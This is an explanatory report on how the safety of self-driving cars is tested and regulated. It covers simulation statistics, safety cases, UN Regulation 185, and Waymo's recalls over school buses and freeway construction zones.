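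Importance sampling was hardly necessary for a system that crashed this often. By the run-count formula, plain simulation would need about 33,000 miles to measure its crash rate to within 10%. For a system as safe as a human driver, plain simulation would need 33 million miles, so importance sampling could save a great deal of time. The highway experiment by Feng and colleagues is better evidence of that benefit because crashes there were far rarer.

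The laps also exposed specific faults in Autoware. It sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout when another vehicle entered at a certain angle and distance, a bug its developers fixed after the researchers reported it. Autoware also stopped at green lights because its prediction software did not account for traffic signals and so predicted that cross traffic would run red lights.

Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware a test resembling a driving exam, with 14 tasks. For each task they chose dozens of situations of varying difficulty and ran each one three times. A single collision meant failure. Autoware passed six tasks and failed eight. These are some of the results:

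| Task | Situations | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle partly in its lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Vehicle turning left across its path | 99 | 56% | Fail |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% | Fail |
| Pedestrian on a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass |

The failures are convincing evidence, more so than the passes. Liu and colleagues give passes a confidence level of 95%, assuming that a car that handles one situation will probably handle similar ones. Li and colleagues tested eight open-source driving systems and found that most did not behave this consistently. Some could pass a difficult test but fail an easier version of it. Betschinske and colleagues also cite evidence that a car's behaviour can change abruptly between neighbouring test cases.

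A more important limitation is that the researchers gave Autoware the exact position of every object, in simulated daylight without rain or fog, so it did not have to perceive anything. The crash rate therefore includes mistakes in prediction and planning, but not failures to see a pedestrian or recognise a mattress. A simulator could include perception by generating realistic camera images and lidar echoes, but any flaw in these would add another source of error.

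Liu and colleagues also tested real vehicles on a track. A Tesla with an older version of FSD passed all ten of its tests, which involved a dummy car turning left across its path and a dummy child crossing the road. Ten passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, and the researchers present them only as a demonstration. In another demonstration, a real car running Autoware drove among virtual vehicles and hit one that had run a red light.

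### Crashes that are another driver's fault

Liu and colleagues argue that Autoware should have driven more cautiously when the other car ran the red light, even though Autoware had the right of way, but Li and colleagues argue that a test should not count such a crash against the car. If a simulated lorry swerves into the car from a metre away, testers learn nothing from the crash about how the car drives. Li and colleagues report that other vehicles were to blame for 151 of 192 crashes found by a search program called AV-Fuzzer, and for all 1,109 crashes produced by another method.

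Whether to count these crashes depends on the purpose of the test. If simulated drivers run red lights as often as real ones, a crash rate for comparison with human drivers should include them, as Waymo's does. Engineers looking for faults to fix should set aside crashes that no driver could have avoided and group duplicates. In one set of tests that Li and colleagues cite, 52 crashes came from only four distinct situations.

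In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into adversarial scenario generation, in which software controls another road user to make the tested car crash. They trained the software to cause crashes that a model of a careful and competent driver would have avoided. On recordings of city traffic, 88.7% of the crashes met this standard, about twice the share for the best earlier generator they tested. The share fell to 76.4% on Chinese highways and 57.5% on German roundabouts.

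These percentages also depend on which model of a careful driver is used. Two alternative models gave 79.7% and 97.1% for the city crashes, and 73.8% were avoidable under all three models. The roundabout result may be low partly because the driver in the main model avoids crashes by braking in its lane, which is less effective when vehicles approach from the side.

Another approach penalises unrealistic behaviour directly. In *Evaluation as Evolution*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) steer a diffusion model of traffic towards crashes, but add a penalty that grows as the traffic departs from what the model learned from real recordings. On city recordings, their software found 9% more collisions than the strongest earlier method. They then retrained the driving system on these failures, which made it more robust. Engineers who retrain a system this way need a separate set of tests afterwards,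 because it may have learned to handle only the kinds of crash this software produces.

### Whether a simulated rate carries over to the road

A simulated crash rate is only as accurate as the models of traffic, sensors and road conditions used to produce it. The weights in importance sampling correct for testing dangerous situations more often than they occur in the model of ordinary traffic, but not for differences between that model and real traffic.

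Small modelling errors can greatly distort the estimated probability of a rare event. In the example where a crash follows if the measurement error exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, if real errors are typically 10% larger than the model assumes, the crash probability is 7.9 in a million, nearly eight times the estimate. The stated error from the 540 simulated runs would still be 10%. Engineers can check this sensitivity with little computation by recalculating the weights of existing runs under a different error model, without new simulations.

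Checking the traffic model means comparing whole distributions, such as those of speeds and gaps between cars, with real data. A simulator can match the averages but still have far too few drivers who follow dangerously closely. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* that realistic simulation has to match such distributions for dangerous events as well as ordinary ones.

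In Liu and colleagues' simulation, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash data, and the mix of crash types was also similar. This agreement is limited evidence that the simulation is realistic, because the researchers had adjusted the simulated drivers' mistakes to match real crash statistics. A simulated driver sometimes fails to notice one of the six nearest vehicles, and they changed how often this happened until the mix of crash types matched. A stronger test would use the same settings on different roads and compare the results with crash records not used in the adjustment.

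Simulated drivers that perfectly match human drivers in ordinary traffic may still not behave as people do around a self-driving car. People may follow the car more closely or cut in more often if they expect it to give way, and crash records from ordinary traffic contain little information about this.

Sensor models need their own checks. Engineers can avoid simulating the sensors by replaying recorded sensor data through new software. But Betschinske and colleagues point out that this works only while the hardware stays the same, since even moving a sensor can change what it detects. Other road users in a replay also cannot react if the new software brakes earlier than the old software did. On a closed track, engineers can repeat a simulated test with real sensors and compare the outcomes, although a track has far simpler surroundings than a city street.

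Many published tests report failure rates without evidence that these reflect what would happen on the road. Li and colleagues criticise this practice, and their main example is the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software in simulation. It adds up failures from easy, difficult and abnormal tests without relating the mix to how often such situations occur. A system could therefore rank above another in simulation and still crash more often in real traffic.

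A company with a large fleet could make a more direct check by simulating the streets and conditions its cars have driven in and comparing the predicted number of crashes with its records. With 80 airbag crashes, Waymo could test such a prediction to within about 11%, but its three serious crashes are too few to be much use.

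## Safety cases, regulation and monitoring after deployment

Road miles, track tests and simulations each leave gaps that the others can partly fill. Developers combine the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument breaks this broad claim into smaller ones that an outsider can check, and supports each with evidence.

Several weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case if they are independent. Suppose an assessor gives even odds that a car reliably detects standing water. Track tests, simulations and road recordings each produce results that are three times as likely if the car is reliable as if it isn't. One of these results alone raises the probability from 50% to 75%. If all three are independent, together they raise the odds to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. But if engineers built the simulation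 from the same recordings and modelled the track tests on the same few floods, the results largely repeat one another, and the probability may be little above 75%.

### A safety case for standing water

Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars will not drive into water too deep to cross safely. It argues that this can happen only if a car takes a flooded road and then either misses the water or fails to stop. The company therefore has to support three smaller claims:

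| Claim | Evidence | Where doubt enters |
|---|---|---|
| Cars avoid most flooded roads | Past weather alerts compared with past floods | Roads in Atlanta flooded in May 2026 before any official warning |
| A car detects standing water in time to stop | 60 track tests without a miss | Water on a test track may be easier to see than a flood at night |
| A car stops for water it has detected | Simulated floods of many depths | Waymo's car in San Antonio detected a flood and drove in |

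The track tests are weaker evidence than they look. By the zero-event bound used for road miles, 60 tests without a miss are consistent with the car missing up to 5% of floods. Suppose it does miss 5%, route planning avoids 80% of flooded roads, and the car stops for 98% of the floods it detects. The chance that a flood on its usual route ends with the car in the water is

0.2 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.98) = 1.4%

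If a fleet's usual routes crossed 500 flooded stretches a year, its vehicles would drive into about seven of them. The company would have to argue that seven is acceptable or improve one of the safeguards.

This calculation assumes that the car detects water equally well on the roads that route planning fails to avoid. Those roads may have flooded suddenly, in heavy rain or darkness, when cameras work worst. If the car detects only 70% of these floods, the chance rises to 6.3%, or about 31 floods a year. Even accurate track tests might not reveal this lower detection rate.

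The argument can also be incomplete. For example, if water rises around a car waiting at a red light, the car ends up in a flood without driving into one. None of the three claims covers this case, so better evidence for them would not make the argument complete.

### Hazards nobody has listed

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken. A camera that works exactly as designed can still fail to show a pedestrian in fog. The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups:

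| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A shallow puddle that the car crosses | A flooded underpass that the car enters |
| Unknown | An odd scene that the car would handle well | Water rising around a waiting car, before anybody has thought of it |

Engineers deal with a known unsafe scenario by improving the car or narrowing its operational design domain, and then testing the change. They search for unknown unsafe scenarios through long drives in varied conditions, randomised simulation and incident analysis, and deal with each one they find in the same way. They can never show that no unknown unsafe scenarios remain, so the standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

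Statistics offers a rough way to estimate how much remains to be found, although ISO 21448 does not require it. If engineers sort N hazardous encounters into kinds, and N₁ kinds have appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is

P(new) ≈ N₁/N

If a fleet has recorded 400 encounters and 20 kinds appeared only once, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is about 5%. This estimate does not measure how dangerous the new kinds will be. It holds only for conditions like those the fleet has already met, so a record from Phoenix cannot be used to predict how often new kinds will appear in snow.

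UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should cover. It lists many topics, including hazards and common mistakes in reasoning. Developers must address some of these and may omit others only if they justify the omission. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or require a particular road test.

The lists can prompt a team to consider a hazard it would have missed, but no list is complete. UL 4600 therefore also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during operation that would show if a claim in the safety case is false. ISO 21448 also includes monitoring in service, but it is mainly a process for finding and reducing hazards. UL 4600 focuses more on whether the resulting argument is complete, and it requires an independent assessment.

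### The United Nations rules

New United Nations rules will make a safety case part of vehicle approval in many countries. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for common vehicle standards, adopted identical requirements under two treaties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties. A manufacturer that gains approval in one of these countries can sell the vehicle in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to recognize each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement.

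Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. The June vote was unanimous, so the regulation will probably take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a much shorter wait of "roughly one month".

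The UN rules apply from SAE Level 3 upwards, so they do not cover driver assistance such as Tesla's FSD (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A system must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Gardner, *UN automated driving regulation*, 2026). The first requirement should also cover dangerous flaws that good average performance hides.

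Neither requirement includes a number. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, objected that the draft did not define the human baseline or explain how to demonstrate equivalence. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer group, also asked how anyone would measure equivalence. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, left manufacturers to choose a method and explain it.

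The choice of model driver an automated car is compared with can decide whether the car passes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² stops after about 24 metres. A driver who brakes equally hard but reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 35 metres and hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h. If the automated car also hits the pedestrian, it does worse than the quicker driver but may match the slower one. Both reaction times are plausible for a careful person, so an authority should check that the manufacturer did not choose its model driver after seeing the results.

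Much of the regulation concerns how the manufacturer works. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, which sets out procedures and responsibilities for finding and controlling risks from design until the vehicles leave service. The draft regulation included periodic internal and external audits, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*.

The manufacturer also has to test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible. Under the draft, authorities could ask for demonstrations or more tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the simulation rules were too prescriptive, because they covered the qualifications of individual staff, and that the draft set no threshold for sufficient testing. The objection about staff is weaker, because a small error in a simulator can change an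 estimated crash rate severalfold, and someone competent has to check for such errors. The missing threshold is a real problem, because two authorities could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence.

Governments are already working on gaps in the rules. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain identified in September some requirements in Regulation 185 that have no provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions that match no requirement. Japan has proposed reviewing how the rules should treat end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to reproduce and trace after a crash.

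### Recording and reporting

The UN rules require vehicles to carry a data storage system for automated driving, which records safety-relevant events. The draft required protection against tampering and a standard electronic interface for retrieving the data. An investigator could use this data to establish whether the system or a person was driving. To establish why the car chose its path, the investigator would also need the records required to rerun its planner.

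Manufacturers also have to monitor their vehicles in service and report problems. According to Consumer Reports, the draft includes three kinds of report: prompt notification of critical events, short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and periodic reports on broader trends. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that the injury threshold, "medical attention", was so broad that it could include someone who went to a pharmacy for a bandage. A higher threshold would reduce the number of trivial reports, which could obscure important ones, but it would also exclude the minor incidents that often give the earliest warning.

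The draft also had a gap in its reporting rule for fallback. It required a report when a car failed to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the state a fallback should achieve. In April, SAE noted that this did not cover a car that reached that condition in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). If a car stopped as designed in a live freeway lane, the stop would not be reportable on that ground, though a resulting crash could be.

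Britain has suggested considering requirements for what a car does when expected remote help does not arrive, a problem Waymo's cars had during the San Francisco power cut.

### American and British rules

The American system relies much more on action after deployment:

| | UN Regulation 185 | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | An authority assesses the safety case | The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards | The government approves and authorises the vehicle |
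| Standard for automated driving | No unreasonable risk, and a competent and careful driver | No federal standard specific to automated driving | A careful and competent driver |
| After deployment | Monitoring and reports to authorities | Crash reports, defect investigations and recalls | Monitoring, with powers to restrict or withdraw authorisation |
| Position in late 2026 | Adopted but not in force | In use, with voluntary guidance under revision | Act passed, with detailed rules still to come |

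Global Technical Regulation 26 does not change American law by itself. Under the 1998 agreement, a country is expected to begin its own process for incorporating a regulation, and to give written reasons if it decides it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The law firm Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly" will not copy the text into its regulations. One obstacle is that federal vehicle standards must be objective enough for a manufacturer to test its own compliance, and a requirement such as driving like a careful person is hard to make that objective.

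NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. In July 2026 it invited comments, due a year later, on possible chapters about subjects including safety cases, remote assistance and work zones, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A company could ignore the guidance without breaking the law, but states have their own powers, and California used them in November against Waymo's freeway driving.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up separate systems for authorising vehicles, licensing operators and supervising cars in use. Gardner expects Britain to rely on the UN rules for technical approval under the Act. Before the Act, the Scottish Law Commission considered whether to require cars to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some people it consulted thought all three standards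 were too low.

In addition to performance tests, European Union law already requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

### School buses

Drivers in the United States generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's recall 25E084, filed in December 2025, shows how a software update can undermine a previously sound safety case.

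Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the new predictions sometimes led the software to classify a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The older feature was reasonable by itself, and the fault appeared only when it interacted with the new predictions, so tests of either part alone could have missed it.

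Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, soon after the company had widely deployed the release. Engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in illegal passes. On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule. It finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

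The violations continued after the fix. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the remedy had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's had recorded six. In one Austin case, a Waymo stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing the street.

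The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 100 incidents, with 40 in the nine weeks between the wide release and the end of the update and 60 in the next 30 weeks of school. The rate would have fallen from 4.4 a week to 2, and the rate per bus may have fallen further if the growing fleet met more buses each week. But halving the rate would still be a poor result for a remedy that was meant to stop the behaviour. Either the remedy did not fully remove the original fault or the cars were also passing buses for other reasons.

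Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. If so, later changes may have worked better than the original fix. But not every case leads to a citation (the first one in Waymo's filing did not), and the period since March includes the summer holidays. The number of illegal passes per thousand stopped buses would be much better evidence, and Waymo should be able to calculate it from its recordings.

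NHTSA has not published enough to settle the matter either. Its notice refers to "a large number of reported incidents", but the total is hidden, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The query was still open in mid-November, and opening it did not mean the agency had found that the remedy had failed.

### Freeway construction zones

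Waymo restricted its freeway driving twice before the June 2026 recall for freeway construction zones. On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

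Measures suited to a closed ramp may have done little to help cars handle a line of cones in the next lane. If a safety case makes only the single claim that cars stay out of construction zones, it could hide that difference, because evidence from ramps would appear to support the whole claim.

Waymo decided on 8 June to issue a recall. Its new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other freeway hazards, and slow the car if it might already be inside one. The company also made it easier for remote workers to help. It began the update on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

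The eleven entries into closed lanes that preceded Waymo's November recall and freeway halt therefore came after this remedy.

The pattern of incidents suggests that a period without incidents after a repair can be misleading. The 13 entries that Waymo dated in its filing happened on only three days, since cars with the same software tend to fail at the same closure. A fleet could drive for weeks without an incident because it met no difficult closures. Before resuming freeway service, Waymo needed evidence of how many varied closures its cars had handled correctly, and freeway miles are a poor substitute.

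### When a safety case becomes paperwork

A company that has decided to launch has a reason to write a safety case that supports the decision. Consumer Reports warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation a safety case could become a "documentation exercise", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its system is safe enough. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should try to show that it is unsafe instead.

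In 2006 a Nimrod aircraft of Britain's air force caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record was already safe. An independent adviser had also failed to catch the error.

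The Nimrod case suggests that sign-off by an outside assessor is not enough. The assessor also needs access to the raw data, time to look for counterexamples and the power to delay a launch. Approval by a public authority, as under Regulation 185, is stronger in this respect than review by a consultant whom the manufacturer pays. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that outside reviewers can remove the subjectivity from a safety case, or that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess complex driving. That may well be true of some authorities today, but it is a reason to hire better assessors rather than leave the judgement to the company.

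Measurable indicators reduce the room for judgement. Suppose a company claims that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of four or more violations in 10,000 encounters would be about 2%. The company could agree in advance that a fourth violation would count against the claim and that its cars would then avoid school bus routes until engineers had found the cause. Without a limit set in advance, the company could easily explain away each violation as an isolated case.

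The indicator has to match the safety claim it is used to support. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested several indicators on human driving data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The gap to the vehicle ahead was one of the best at separating crashes from normal driving. Given one crash and one example of normal driving, it would identify the crash about 88% of the time. But a car can pass a school bus or enter an empty closed lane without coming close to another vehicle, so this indicator could miss the behaviour behind both Waymo recalls.

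Public evidence lets people other than the company and the regulator check the safety case. Consumer Reports wants companies to report their automated miles, whether a car had left its operational design domain, and whether a remote worker was involved. Manufacturers worry about trade secrets, and a full safety case could contain many. Publishing only the main claims, the limits set in advance and the results would reveal much less about the software. A school district with cameras on its buses, for example, could then compare the company's count of illegal passes with its own.
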